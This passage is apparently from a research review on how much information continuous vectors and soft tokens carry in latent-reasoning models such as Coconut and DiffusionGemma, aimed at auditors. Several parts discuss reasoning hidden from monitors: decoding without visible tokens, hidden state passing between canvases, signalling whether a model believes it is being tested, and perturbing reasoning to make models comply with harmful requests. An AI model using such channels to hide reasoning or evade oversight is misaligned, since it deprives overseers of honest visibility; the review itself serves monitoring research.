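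Llama-3.1-8B could read 1,568 tokens of book text from one vector. The next length tested was 2,048, so the true limit is between the two. Results for fan fiction were almost the same, which suggests the model wasn't simply reciting memorised books. It could read 792 tokens of random words.

| Model | Storage of one vector at 16 bits | Longest book text, tokens | Longest random text, tokens | Information gain, books | Information gain, random |
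|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 12,288 bits | 80 | 65 | 396 | 501 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 32,768 bits | 160 | 139 | 793 | 1,108 |
| Mamba-1.4B | 32,768 bits | 512 | 288 | 1,600 | 2,062 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 32,768 bits | 512 | 316 | 2,120 | 2,265 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 65,536 bits | 1,568 | 792 | 4,866 | 4,541 |

The last two columns show why the lengths differ. A language model can predict part of any English text on its own, so the vector has to supply only what the model couldn't have predicted. Cross-entropy measures how much of a text the model fails to predict. A token adds 1 bit if the model gives it a probability of one half and 10 bits if the probability is 1/1,024, and the cross-entropy of the text is the sum over its tokens. Information gain is the cross-entropy without the vector minus the cross-entropy with it.

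Kuratov and colleagues found that when a text was too long to fit, the vector reduced its cross-entropy by about the same amount whatever its length. Texts whose total cross-entropy was below that amount fit perfectly. The amount is therefore a capacity, and it depends more on the model than on the text. For Llama-3.2-1B, it is a little over 2,100 in the paper's units. Book passages typically have a cross-entropy of 4 per token, so about 525 tokens should fit, and the measured length was 512. Random words typically have a cross-entropy of 7 per token, so about 300 tokens should fit, and the measured length was 316.

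The paper labels its figures as bits, but they may be in nats, the unit that machine-learning software normally uses. One nat equals about 1.44 bits. The random texts allow a rough check. Choosing one word out of 100,000 takes 16.6 bits, so if a word averages two tokens, 792 tokens take about 6,600 bits. The reported gain of 4,541 is too small if it is in bits, but if it is in nats, it equals about 6,550 bits. Llama-3.1-8B's capacity for book text is therefore either 4,866 or about 7,000 bits, which is 7% or 11% of the storage.

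An auditor can't work out this share from the vector's size. Pythia-1.4B and Llama-3.2-1B have vectors of the same size, but the newer Llama model read almost three times as much from one. Kuratov and colleagues suggest that better training explains the difference. An auditor can therefore learn little about one model from another's figure, and a later version of the same model might read more from the same channel.

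Capacity also grows with the number of vectors. Llama-3.2-1B reproduced 7,168 tokens from 16 vectors, somewhat less than 16 times the most it could reproduce from one. This matters for designs such as DiffusionGemma, which pass many vectors at once.

In *Memory Tokens* (2025), a frozen model regenerated a sentence word for word from one optimised embedding. In *Exploring the Hidden Capacity of LLMs for One-Step Text Generation* (2025), a frozen model produced accurate text in a single pass instead of one token at a time. *On the Semantic and Syntactic Information Encoded in Proto-Tokens* (2026) describes a set-up of this kind, with one optimised vector in the first position and copies of a second in all the others. A model can therefore decode at least some of the content in parallel, without first writing it in tokens that a monitor could see.

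### What a model can read and what it writes

An optimiser found the vectors in the cramming experiment by trying thousands of small changes, using the target text throughout. A language model that feeds back its own hidden state instead produces the vector in one pass, without testing how well a later step can read it. The result therefore measures a vector's usable capacity rather than the information a model actually passes to itself.

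Networks trained to write such vectors do far worse than the optimiser. According to Kuratov and colleagues, these networks typically compress no more than about ten tokens into each vector without loss. Some reach ratios of up to 480 to 1, but the quality then suffers badly.

The optimised vectors also make a poor code. Starting from different random points, the optimiser found vectors for the same text that were hardly more alike than vectors for different texts. When Kuratov and colleagues moved in a straight line from one such vector to another, the model made mistakes somewhere along every line they examined. Using many vectors for one message wastes capacity, and it prevents an auditor from building a dictionary by recording what one vector decodes to and assuming that its neighbours decode to much the same text. A single vector also takes up more disk space than the text it encodes,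 about 8,200 bytes against 6,500.

Soft tokens are also limited to the convex hull of the embeddings. The optimiser could put its vector anywhere, and the best vector for a long text may well lie outside that hull.

The gap between reading and writing could narrow if developers train models to write for a particular reader. In *Tools Need Not Speak in Text*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to compress search results into a few vectors for a frozen AI agent. They used gradients passed back through the agent to train the compressor, so that the agent would take the same next action as it would after reading the full text. On one set of questions, the agent's average input fell from 14,362 tokens to 1,767, and its answers improved. This shows that a trained network can write useful vectors in one pass, with no separate search for each text. It doesn't show that the vectors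 contained the full text, since the compressor could drop anything that didn't affect the next action. In Coconut, the same kind of training signal flows through the thoughts.

### Is a vector worth a thousand tokens?

By one measure, the popular figure is about right for Llama-3.1-8B, the best model in the cramming experiment. One vector replaced 1,568 tokens of English, and the model got about 1,094 more tokens right with the vector than without it. But those tokens were fairly predictable and carried much less information than their maximum of 17 bits each. Measured against that maximum, the vector was equivalent to about 290 to 410 tokens, depending on the unit. For Pythia-160M, the figure was only 25 to 37.

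A vector can carry hundreds of times as much information as a token to a capable model, provided that something other than that model composed the vector. People are wrong to treat this as the amount of information a model sends itself.

Coconut's results suggest that capacity may matter little. On GSM8K, the GPT-2 version used six thoughts of 768 numbers each, which can store 147,456 bits at 32 bits per number. The ordinary model wrote about 25 tokens, which carry at most 390 bits. Coconut had almost 380 times the capacity but scored nearly nine points lower. Accuracy doesn't measure information, but if Coconut had made good use of anything close to its full capacity, it should at least have matched the ordinary model.

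How the model learns matters more than how much a vector can hold. Chen, Leong and colleagues trained GPT-2 to use continuous thoughts and rewarded it only for the final answer. It did no better than a model that answered directly, although the thoughts had plenty of capacity. The gradients reached the first thought but faded at the later ones. When they also trained it to predict the written steps from its thoughts, performance recovered substantially. They warn that a high-dimensional state may contain noise and spurious patterns as well as useful computation.

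*13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs* considers another objection, that tokens may divide the space of vectors into the categories that matter, so the information lost in sampling is mostly superfluous. The essay replies that it would be strange if words made for human speech were the best medium for a machine that can use rich vectors. Both points are plausible, but neither settles how much a given model loses, which probably depends on the task. A model that has just worked out a number needs to pass on only a few digits, while one comparing dozens of routes through a graph may need to pass on more information than a single token can hold.

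The comparison also covers only one step of the chain. A sequence of 3,855 tokens has the same nominal capacity as a single 4,096-number vector, and reasoning models often write that many tokens.

### Small noise and effective precision

Choosing a token removes small errors, which is an advantage of text that these capacity figures don't measure. Suppose the logits for *left* and *right* are 3.0 and 1.0. If noise changes them to 2.8 and 1.3, a decoder that always picks the higher one still picks *left*, and the next step receives exactly the same embedding as it would have without the noise. With a continuous thought, the next step receives the noisy vector itself.

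Zou, Xiong and Liu (2026), in *Capabilities and Fundamental Limits of Latent Chain-of-Thought*, tested this with two versions of GPT-2, one trained to reason in text and the other with Coconut's method. They added Gaussian noise to the Coconut model's hidden state at each of its six latent steps. In the text model, they added noise to the last hidden state just before it became logits. They then increased the noise and measured how much of its original accuracy each model kept.

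The text model's accuracy held steady under small noise and then dropped sharply, as one would expect if noise has no effect until it is strong enough to change the top-scoring token. The latent model lost accuracy as soon as there was any noise, and much faster on GSM8K than on ProsQA.

Zou, Xiong and Liu attribute the second result to the difference between the tasks. Arithmetic requires an exact number, while in a graph search many slightly different vectors can lead to the right answer. But there are two other possible explanations. A ProsQA question offers two candidates, so guessing gives about 50%, and a model that starts at 97% can hardly lose more than half of its accuracy, whereas accuracy on GSM8K can fall almost to zero. Noise may also do little damage on ProsQA because the model relies little on its thoughts there. Hao and colleagues found that fixed pause tokens worked almost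 as well on that task.

The comparison with text has limits too. The noise in the text model was added at the one point where choosing a token can remove it. Noise inside the layers would also have reached the key-value cache, where choosing a token doesn't remove it. A decoder that samples at random would have been less steady under noise, because even small noise shifts the probabilities slightly. The experiment used one small model, one random seed and about 300 questions per task. The immediate decline on GSM8K is still good evidence that a continuous thought lacks a token's safety margin against noise.

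Noise can also build up from one thought to the next. Let L be the most by which a step can stretch the distance between two nearby vectors. If each step adds fresh noise of variance σ² to each of d numbers, the average squared error after M steps is at most

dσ² (1 + L² + L⁴ + … + L^(2(M−1))).

With L = 1, six steps can multiply the squared error of a single step by 6, and with L = 1.5 by 103. Zou, Xiong and Liu present this as the exact size of the error, but they prove only that it can't be larger. A trained model might shrink some errors along the way.

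Even a model that runs without added noise has rounding errors, and the same formula gives a rough estimate of how much information they remove. When the SNR is high, multiplying the squared error by 6 removes ½ log₂ 6, or 1.3 bits per number, and multiplying it by 103 removes 3.3. A thought may therefore start with 10 or more meaningful bits per number and have several fewer by the end of the chain.

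An auditor can estimate B_eff for a given model and task by finding the strongest noise that leaves performance unchanged, comparing it with the typical size of the vectors, and calculating ½ log₂(1 + SNR). If performance is unchanged with noise a tenth as large as the signal, the model needs at most 3.3 bits per number, or about 2,560 bits for one of GPT-2's vectors. If the noise can be as large as the signal, the model needs at most half a bit per number, or 384 bits per vector.

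The test gives a useful upper limit on the information the model needs from each thought only when performance holds up under noise, which shows that the model can do without finer detail. On GSM8K, performance fell as soon as noise was added, so the test gives no useful limit there. This drop doesn't prove that the model stores thousands of bits in each thought, since a single number stored in a fragile way would produce the same curve. It does suggest that even a small amount of noise, added as a safeguard, would reduce this kind of model's accuracy on arithmetic.

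## Cutting the vectors in DiffusionGemma down to a few tokens

Each row of DiffusionGemma's matrix S is the self-conditioning vector for one position. The vector has 2,816 numbers, as *Audio-Native Speech Recognition with a Frozen Discrete-Diffusion Language Model* (2026) confirms, and can store 45,056 bits. Engels and colleagues tested how much of this the model needs by discarding most of each vector and checking whether the model could still solve problems.

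Each row is a soft token, so they could truncate it, keeping the most probable tokens and discarding the model's predictions about the rest.

### How to repeat the experiment

DiffusionGemma's weights are open, so anyone with a suitable chip can run the test.

1. Run the model with thinking switched on and the default sampler settings.
2. At each step, copy the logits after the sampler has divided them by the temperature, and turn the copy into probabilities.
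3. At each position, keep either the k most probable tokens or every token with a probability of at least p.
4. Add up the probabilities of all the other tokens and share the total equally among them.
5. Multiply the new list by the embedding table to get the new row of S. Leave the original probabilities alone, so that the sampler draws and accepts tokens as usual.
6. Score the model on a set of tests for several values of k and p, and compare it with the unaltered model.

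Suppose the vocabulary has five tokens, with probabilities of 0.60 for *left*, 0.25 for *right*, 0.10 for *wait*, 0.04 for *stop* and 0.01 for *turn*. With k = 2, *left* and *right* keep their probabilities. The other three share the remaining 0.15 equally, so each gets 0.05, and *wait* is no longer more likely than *turn*.

If K is the set of tokens kept, the new vector is

x′ = Σ_{i∈K} p_i e_i + (1 − Σ_{i∈K} p_i) ē,

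where ē is the average embedding of the discarded tokens. When K contains eight tokens out of 262,144, ē is almost the same at every position, so it tells the next step almost nothing. Its weight adds nothing either, because it is whatever the kept tokens leave over.

Soft Thinking would rescale the surviving probabilities of 0.60 and 0.25 to 0.71 and 0.29, whereas Engels and colleagues' method leaves them unchanged. The difference matters most when k = 1. With their method, the vector is 60% *left* and 40% average embedding if *left* has a probability of 0.60, and 98% *left* if it has a probability of 0.98. Soft Thinking's rule would make both vectors exactly the embedding of *left*.

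A single kept token therefore carries the model's confidence as well as the token's name. The name takes 18 bits and a 16-bit probability adds at most 16 more, for a maximum of 34. Eight tokens take about 129 bits for the names and at most 128 for the probabilities, or 257 in all. The full vector could store 175 times as much. But even with one token, an overseer who logs only the name could miss nearly half of what the vector can hold.

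The number of tokens kept by the cutoff at p depends on the model's confidence. With p = 0.03, at most 33 tokens can qualify at one position, and if one token has a probability above 0.97, it is the only one kept. If no token reaches 0.03, the rule keeps none, and the row becomes the average embedding of the whole vocabulary. The next step then receives no information except that the model was unsure.

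### Eight tokens are enough on standard tests

Engels and colleagues truncated every row at every step. They tested the model on two coding benchmarks (Natural2Code and LiveCodeBench), problems based on the AMC, AIME and International Mathematical Olympiad competitions, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

Performance tended to improve as k rose and as p fell. The model matched its unaltered performance once it kept eight tokens per position, or every token with a probability of at least 3%. With tighter limits, it performed worse.

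The 3% result is the more informative of the two. Late in the process, the model is often nearly certain of one token, and the other seven in a top-eight list have tiny probabilities. Keeping them preserves a lot of detail that the model may not need. The 3% rule drops them, and the model did as well without them.

These are averages, though, and an average can hide a few problems on which the model does need the discarded part. DiffusionGemma scores 73.2% on GPQA Diamond, according to Google DeepMind. The benchmark has 198 questions, so chance alone moves a score at that level by about three points. If truncation made the model fail four questions it would otherwise have answered correctly, the score would fall by two points, too little to distinguish from noise. Engels and colleagues list the search for such problems among their open questions.

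### An unfamiliar vector can cause failures of its own

Performance drops with fewer than eight tokens, possibly because the model needed the missing information. The altered vector might instead have disrupted the model because it was unlike anything in training. This problem, called distribution shift, affects every experiment that changes a vector and measures the effect.

Flattening creates vectors of this unfamiliar kind because it gives all the improbable tokens the same weight. In an ordinary prediction, even among improbable tokens, a near-synonym of the leading word gets much more probability than a random word does. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that the unfamiliarity could make truncation look more harmful than it is.

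They suggest other ways to fill the gap. Setting the discarded tokens to zero makes the model look more certain than it was, and with k = 1, completely certain at every position. Filling in each token's general frequency in text would look more natural. Frequencies that depend on the preceding one or two tokens would look even more natural, but would put back some information about the context.

*CALR* (2026) shows that distribution shift can make vectors seem to contain essential reasoning when they don't. It tested a different model, RoT, which reasons in continuous vectors before it answers. Accuracy stayed at 0.43 when every question got the same constant vectors, and was 0.42 when questions got each other's, so what the vectors held about a particular question made almost no difference. Deleting the vectors or replacing them with random ones cut accuracy to 0.01 because the model then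 had unfamiliar input in those positions.

The recovery at eight tokens is good evidence that the model doesn't need the discarded tokens. Truncation also causes a distribution shift, but an unfamiliar input usually makes a model worse, so the shift is unlikely to have hidden a real need for those tokens. The losses below eight tokens are ambiguous because either the shift or the missing tokens could have caused them.

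Setting S to zero throughout is a useful addition to truncation, because it removes the whole channel while giving DiffusionGemma an input that it should have learned to handle. In the fine-tuning recipe that Google DeepMind released with the model, half the examples have a self-conditioning vector of zero. *Denoising Hierarchical Representations* (2026) lists several other diffusion models that use zeros for half or three quarters of their training examples.

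### One token is enough with a gentler sampler

In August 2026, other researchers repeated the truncation experiment and looked at what the model wrote when it failed. Often it repeated one token over and over and never reached an answer.

DiffusionGemma was prone to repetition loops before anyone truncated its vectors. Google DeepMind reports that an earlier version, from before reinforcement learning, often began with sensible reasoning and then started repeating itself when it had only 48 steps. Once in a loop, the model assigned very high probability to the next repetition, so the entropy collapsed and the stopping rule ended the canvas early. Later training removed most of the loops, but the released model still occasionally writes something like "the the the", which Google DeepMind attributes to the small number of steps.

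A looping answer scores zero whether or not the discarded tokens contained anything useful, so the August researchers changed the sampler to make loops less likely.

| Setting | Default sampler | Gentler sampler |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum denoising steps | 48 | 96 |
| Temperature, first step to last | 0.8 to 0.4 | 1.0 to 0.5 |
| Entropy budget for accepting tokens | 0.1 | 0.02 |

The smaller entropy budget makes the sampler accept fewer tokens at once. With entropies of 0.01, 0.03, 0.04, 0.30 and 0.90, for example, it accepts two tokens instead of four. The higher temperatures make the model's predictions less extreme, and doubling the number of steps makes the temperature fall more slowly. Both changes should make an early guess less likely to dominate the canvas.

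With these settings, the model kept most of its performance when each vector was cut to its top token, and all three changes contributed to this. The researchers concluded that the other tokens weren't essential for these problems, and that truncation had probably pushed the model outside its training distribution.

### Extra steps may replace what the vectors lost

The gentler sampler stops the loops, but it also lets the model take more steps, which might make up for the information lost at each step. If so, the one-token result would show only that the model can manage without wide vectors when it has more steps, not that it never used them.

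A position passes 24 candidates in total whether it passes two at each of 12 steps or one at each of 24. This count is only a rough guide to the trade, because the extra steps might repeat the same leading token without restoring the runner-up. The extra steps seem more likely to help in two other ways. Each one runs the whole network again, which could recompute what the vector lost. And when the sampler accepts fewer tokens at a time, the model can base each choice on more of the text already on the canvas, so readable tokens could carry information that used to be in S.

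In a Google DeepMind test without early stopping or falling temperatures, the unaltered DiffusionGemma improved steadily up to 48 steps and gained little after that. This counts against the simplest explanation, that any model does better with more steps. If the same holds under the gentler sampler, the extra steps help the truncated model in particular, either by preventing loops or by replacing lost information.

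Shen, Ku and colleagues (2026) provide direct evidence that S saves steps. *One Block Ahead* speeds up DiffusionGemma by starting on the next canvas while the model is still working on the current one. When the current canvas is finished, the next one takes its place and keeps the progress it has made. They varied what the next canvas kept and measured how many later passes each early pass saved, averaged over ten benchmarks.

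| What the next canvas keeps | Later passes saved per early pass | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No early start | 0 | 84.07% |
| Tokens, S and the step count | 0.54 | 82.70% |
| Tokens and S | 0.41 | 82.69% |
| S only | 0.32 | 83.93% |
| Tokens only | 0.25 | 83.55% |
| Tokens only, with S off during the early passes | 0.02 | 84.11% |

S alone helped more than the tokens alone. With S switched off during the early passes, the early start saved almost no passes. By Shen and colleagues' formula, a canvas that needs 15 passes from scratch would settle after about 11 if it inherited S, and after almost 15 if it inherited tokens from early passes without S. Accuracy hardly changed between these two versions, because the model kept running passes until it was confident.

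This supports the idea that DiffusionGemma can use more steps in place of wide vectors, but it doesn't show whether that works under truncation. The experiment removed S completely, whereas truncation would leave one token per position. The experiment also restored S for the later passes, so the steady accuracy doesn't mean the model can do without it altogether.

A better version of the August experiment would run both the full vectors and the one-token vectors with each sampler, then change the number of steps, the temperatures and the entropy budget one at a time. It would also record how many passes the model actually makes and count looping answers separately from wrong ones. If the one-token model matches the full model at an equal number of passes, extra steps can't be the explanation.

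For now, eight tokens, or a 3% cutoff, is enough for DiffusionGemma at its normal speed, while one token is enough for a slower version.

### A runner-up letter can change the answer

The benchmarks might not require several candidates at once, so the August researchers looked for tasks on which the runners-up would matter. In one, they told DiffusionGemma to pick a letter from A to W, write it, and then write the letter three places later in the alphabet. It might answer "G, J".

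They paused the model partway through denoising and added probability to a different letter at the first position, always keeping it less probable than the leading letter. When they added some H while G was still the most probable, the model's leading answer at the second position changed one step later from J, three places after G, to K, three places after H. They repeated this with other letters and averaged over many runs. Probability rose mainly for the letter three places after the added one, and fell for J, the original answer.

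Someone who read only the top token at each position would have seen G followed by K, with no explanation for the error. The explanation was in the second-ranked token at the first position, and cutting the vector down to one token would have removed it.

The researchers also added several letters at once. They counted a trial as a success only if every added letter's matching answer rose more than the other possible answers did on average. If each answer were equally likely to land above or below that average, three letters would all succeed by luck one time in eight. The model succeeded more often than chance, so it could shift several letters in parallel.

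There is a natural way for a network to do this. Suppose it places the 26 letters around a circle. Moving three places along is then a rotation of 3/26 of a turn, or about 42°, and rotation is a linear operation. If R stands for the rotation, then

R(0.6 g + 0.4 h) = 0.6 R(g) + 0.4 R(h) = 0.6 j + 0.4 k.

Rotating a mixture of G and H gives the same mixture of J and K, so the model would need no separate mechanism to handle both. Nobody has confirmed that DiffusionGemma works this way, but the results on other tasks are consistent with it. The researchers found no significant effect when the task was to multiply the letter's position by three or to take an absolute value, neither of which is a single rotation. Taking the absolute value of a mixture can even give the wrong answer, because −2 and 2 average to 0, while both have an absolute value of 2.

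So the parallel computation seems to be limited to operations that work on mixtures more or less automatically. The experiment also tests what the model *can* read from S. The researchers added the extra letters themselves, and the model may rarely create such mixtures on its own.

### A palindrome that changes halfway

To find a case without any added candidates, the researchers asked DiffusionGemma for a word palindrome, a sentence whose words are in the same order when read backwards. In the first few steps the canvas read "All leaves fall when leaves fall all", which isn't a palindrome because its second word is *leaves* and its second-to-last is *fall*. The model then switched to a correct answer, "All for one and one for all".

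The words of the second sentence started with almost no probability and became more likely over several steps, while the first sentence was still more probable. The researchers could prevent the switch to the second sentence by removing the probability of its words partway through. The second sentence therefore influenced the result during normal operation before it was visible on the canvas.

Engels and colleagues had left open whether the model can hold two sentences with different meanings at once, and the palindrome seems to be a case where it does. They had found no convincing example, but they had seen the model hold two versions of a sentence when it was unsure whether a number would have one digit or two, a difference that moved all the later words by one place.

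This is a single prompt, though, and the researchers found it by searching for such behaviour, so it is weak evidence of how often this happens. Anyone repeating the test should remove the words only from S and leave them available to the sampler. Otherwise the sampler can't choose the second sentence, and preventing the switch would prove nothing about the vectors.

In both tasks the runners-up were ordinary letters or words, so anyone logging the few highest probabilities would have seen them. Truncating to one token would have removed them, but neither case involves information that only the model could read.

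### The discarded bits are still available to the model

Truncation measures how much of each vector a model needs for particular tests, given its current training. The results for DiffusionGemma are good evidence that ordinary coding, mathematics and science problems don't require more than a few tokens per vector, but they don't show that S can't carry more. The normal software still passes the full vector between steps, and further training could teach the model to use the parts it now ignores.

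Changes to the software can matter too, even without any training. Normally, only finished text passes from one canvas to the next. In Shen and colleagues' faster method, the next canvas builds up its S while attending to the unfinished current canvas, and the method keeps that S. Hidden information can then pass between canvases without first appearing in finished text. An auditor who tested truncation with the default software would have to test it again with this method.

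A small amount of information can also be enough to cause harm. For example, the model could easily use the confidence of one kept token to encode whether it believes it is being tested, which is a single yes-or-no fact. A high benchmark score under truncation wouldn't rule this out, because most benchmark problems give the model no reason to send such a signal.

Engels and colleagues suggest fine-tuning DiffusionGemma to reason strategically between denoising steps while keeping that reasoning out of its final answer. Truncating that model's vectors would be a much harder test. If truncating them to eight tokens stopped the hidden reasoning while ordinary performance held up, the reasoning must have depended on the discarded part. If the reasoning continued, the remaining tokens would be enough to carry it.

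## Replacing and corrupting soft tokens and latent thoughts

Truncation works on DiffusionGemma because each of its vectors comes from a list of token probabilities, which researchers can shorten. A continuous thought has no such list, so to find out what it contributes, researchers replace or corrupt the whole vector and check whether the model's answer changes.

### Ways to alter a thought

Suppose a model has produced six continuous thoughts about problem A. Before it answers, a researcher replaces them with the six it produced for problem B. If the model still solves problems about as often after such swaps, it doesn't need anything in the thoughts that is specific to the problem. Other alterations change different things:

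| Alteration | If accuracy holds up | If accuracy falls |
|---|---|---|
| Swap in another problem's thoughts | the model needs nothing problem-specific from them | the model uses their content |
| Use one constant vector, such as an average thought | same as for a swap | the model uses their content, or the constant is unfamiliar |
| Use random noise of the same length | any vector of that length will do | the content matters, or the noise is unfamiliar |
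| Delete the thoughts | the model can manage without them | the content or the extra positions matter, or the shorter input is unfamiliar |
| Project out a direction | the model can manage without that direction | the direction matters, provided that removing a random one does less harm |

Projecting out a direction removes the part of a vector that lies along it. For example, projecting (1, 0) out of (3, 4) leaves (0, 4).

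An altered thought still occupies a position in the sequence, and later layers can attend to the question from that position. A model may therefore use the position for extra computation, as it does with filler tokens, while ignoring the vector placed there. It might also have two ways to reach the answer and use the second when the thoughts are removed. In that case, an unchanged answer doesn't prove that the thoughts had no influence when they were present.

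Researchers also need to show that the test can detect dependence, which they can do by making the same swap in a written chain of thought. They need to control for randomness too. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, for example, uses fixed random seeds where generation isn't deterministic.

A vector can hold readable reasoning that the model never uses. *CALR* tested DLR-SFT, which stores its reasoning in discrete codes. A decoder could recover intermediate steps from the codes, but accuracy stayed between 0.51 and 0.53 when the researchers swapped the codes, replaced them with a constant or noise, or deleted them. Hiding the question from the answering stage cut accuracy to 0.01, so the model was answering from the question alone.

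### A soft token mostly acts as its top token

Wu and colleagues ran Soft Thinking, which feeds back probability-weighted mixtures of token embeddings, on competition problems with QwQ-32B. At each of nearly a million steps, they had the model predict the next token from the full mixture, from its most probable token alone, and from its second most probable token alone. The mixture gave almost the same prediction as the top token, while the second token alone often gave a completely different one.

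That alone proves little, because one token dominates most mixtures. Wu and colleagues therefore picked steps where the top two tokens led to different continuations, and set their weights to 0.6 and 0.4 by hand. They then read the intermediate layers with the logit lens, which turns a hidden state into token probabilities as if it came from the last layer. In the first two or three layers, the most probable words for the mixture overlapped with those for both tokens. In later layers, the second token's words faded and the top token's dominated. Wu and colleagues call such models "single-threaded reasoners". Soft Thinking also produces text similar to what the model writes when it always picks the most probable token.

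Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026), in *The Illusion of Superposition?*, studied three kinds of model: existing models given soft tokens without further training, pretrained models fine-tuned with Coconut's method, and small models trained from scratch with continuous thoughts. In the first kind, QwQ-32B and Qwen2-1.5B, they replaced the soft token with its highest-weighted token at every fiftieth step. The new hidden states had average cosine similarities of 0.996 and 0.998 with the originals, where 1 means two vectors point in the same direction.

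However, the swap hardly changed the input. The average entropy of QwQ-32B's mixtures was about 0.26 bits, roughly the same as for a choice between two tokens with probabilities of 96% and 4%. When the model was less certain, it was often choosing between prepositions or punctuation marks. The experiment is therefore better evidence that real soft tokens contain few alternatives than that the model would ignore alternatives if it had them.

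In *The Dynamics of Continuous Mixture Collapse in Language Models*, Backour (2026) tested richer mixtures on newer models. Backour built vectors that were, for example, half *blood*, a quarter *grass* and a quarter *sky*, and asked for the colour. A faithful blend would give *red* a probability of 50%, but the average was 99.5%.

Training causes much of this. Backour scored how well hidden states kept the proportions of two-token mixtures, from 0 for a hard switch at the halfway point to 1 for perfect preservation. The smallest Qwen3.5 model, with 0.8 billion parameters, scored 0.632, and the largest, with 27 billion, scored 0.130. With random weights, the same architectures scored 0.818 and 0.611, respectively. On this evidence, larger models are worse at keeping several candidates in one soft token.

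### How a small lead grows

Even a transformer that kept the proportions perfectly would lose them over several steps. Suppose a mixture has weight w on token A and 1 − w on token B, and write u = 2w − 1, so that u is 0 for an even mixture and 1 for pure A. After reading A alone, the model gives some log-odds to A's continuation over B's. After reading B alone, it gives others. Call half the difference between the two L. If neither continuation has an overall advantage, Backour shows that

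u_next = tanh(Lu/2).

When L is above 2, the leading token's weight grows at every step. With L = 4, a weight of 0.55 becomes 0.60, then 0.69, 0.82, 0.93 and 0.97. When L is between 0 and 2, the weights drift towards an even split, and a 70/30 mixture becomes impossible to tell from a 30/70 one. The original proportions are lost in both cases. In Qwen3.5-4B and Gemma-4-E4B, the measured L was mostly above 2.

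For an existing model that runs plain Soft Thinking, a log of the top tokens therefore captures nearly everything the mixtures contribute at most steps. But Wu and colleagues found some steps where the mixture led to a different prediction than its top token alone would have, and over a long chain these steps gradually made the text diverge from what the top tokens would have produced.

### Logic puzzles and arithmetic give opposite results

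Coconut, which feeds hidden states back into the model, had its most impressive result on the ProsQA logic puzzles. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 and three SmolLM2 models on these puzzles and then deleted the latent thoughts. GPT-2 scored 99.0% with or without them, and the largest drop for any model was from 93.3% to 92.3%. The thoughts also showed no sign of a search, as the final answer was the leading candidate from the first position onwards. The models seem to have found the answer in a single pass through the question and then copied it to the later positions.

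Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, repeated the deletion test with GPT-2 and also ran it on arithmetic. They included a model that went through Coconut's training stages with learned pause tokens instead of fed-back vectors, and a version of Coconut that was trained on stages out of order 30% of the time. The table gives accuracy before and after deleting the thoughts.

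| Model | ProsQA, with → without | GSM8K, with → without |
|---|---|---|
| Pause tokens | 95.4% → 95.6% | 26.4% → 21.4% |
| Coconut | 98.0% → 97.8% | 35.7% → 7.7% |
| Coconut, stages mixed | 96.0% → 91.8% | 30.8% → 39.1% |
| CODI | 80.0% → 80.0% | 41.8% → 25.6% |

On arithmetic, Coconut and CODI, which learns its thoughts by imitating its own written reasoning, both lose a lot of accuracy without their thoughts. Part of Coconut's drop is probably due to the unfamiliar input, since GPT-2 trained to answer directly scored 16.5% in the original Coconut experiments, about twice Coconut's 7.7% without thoughts here. The version with mixed stages did better without thoughts, perhaps because its training included more examples with written steps and it went back to writing them.

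A second test avoids the problem of unfamiliar vectors. Aswal and colleagues ran the model on one problem and saved its internal states. They then ran it on a different problem, restored the saved states at chosen positions, and measured how far its predictions moved back towards those for the first problem. On ProsQA, restoring the thoughts had no effect, while restoring the question had a large one. On arithmetic, restoring all the thoughts together had a stronger effect than restoring any other position in Coconut and CODI, even though the model had been given the second problem's question. This is good evidence that the arithmetic thoughts contain information about the problem and that the model uses it.

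Aswal and colleagues also looked for the parts of the vector responsible for this influence. They found the directions in which small changes most affected the model's error, and projected them out. On GSM8K, this reduced accuracy in every model, while removing the same number of random directions did not. On ProsQA, removing the sensitive directions had no effect, but amplifying them by large factors changed more answers than amplifying random ones did. They conclude that influence is a matter of degree. But an effect that appears only under large amplification is evidence that these directions could affect the model's answers, not that the model normally uses them.

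The same study weakens the older evidence that Coconut searches breadth-first. When the researchers read out candidate categories after each thought, a model with pause tokens showed the same pattern as Coconut, with probability concentrating on the correct branch, even though the pause-token model feeds no hidden state back. On arithmetic, the pause-token positions also contained correct intermediate results more often than CODI's positions did. Researchers who find such a pattern in a vector therefore still need to show that changing the vector changes the answer.

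### Swaps in models of 7 and 8 billion parameters

In *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025) swapped reasoning between questions in four larger models. The questions came from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Each model had one version that wrote out its reasoning and one that used five Coconut thoughts.

| Model | Written reasoning, before → after swap | Answers changed | Coconut, before → after swap | Answers changed |
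|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 62.8% → 43.4% | 52.8% | 60.9% → 61.0% | 17.9% |
| Llama 2 7B | 75.2% → 25.3% | 73.1% | 39.7% → 40.6% | 7.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 75.2% → 37.3% | 62.3% | 71.3% → 69.9% | 11.4% |
| Falcon 3 7B | 70.5% → 23.7% | 74.9% | 74.4% → 71.0% | 23.1% |

Replacing a model's written reasoning with reasoning from another source could reduce its accuracy on MMLU to 25%, the level expected from guessing. Replacing its latent thoughts in the same way changed some answers but made almost no difference to accuracy. This shows that the latent thoughts did little on MMLU, which mostly tests knowledge that a model can recall without them. The models had learned to use latent thoughts on logic puzzles, so the result doesn't show that the thoughts would do little on a task they were trained for.

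A perturbation test gave a similar contrast. The researchers trained a linear classifier to detect harmful requests from the hidden states, then made the smallest change to the reasoning that would make the classifier label a request harmless. Changing the written reasoning made the model comply in 50% of cases for Llama 3 and 57.9% for Llama 2, while changing the Coconut thoughts did so in 5% and 0%. With Qwen the gap was small, at 11.9% for written reasoning and 9.6% for Coconut thoughts. Written reasoning usually takes up many more than five positions, which gives the changes more chances to have an effect.

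Zhang, Tang and colleagues then asked whether Coconut models learn shortcuts. They trained Llama 3 on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts, and added a passage about the correct answer to each training question. The model came to rely on the passage: its accuracy was close to 100% when the test passage pointed to the right answer, 13% without a passage, and close to zero when the passage pointed to a wrong answer. Errors with these misleading passages rose sharply in the second round of training, when thoughts first replaced written steps. But there was no comparison model that kept writing out its steps through the same rounds, so we can't tell whether the rise came from the thoughts or from training longer on misleading data.

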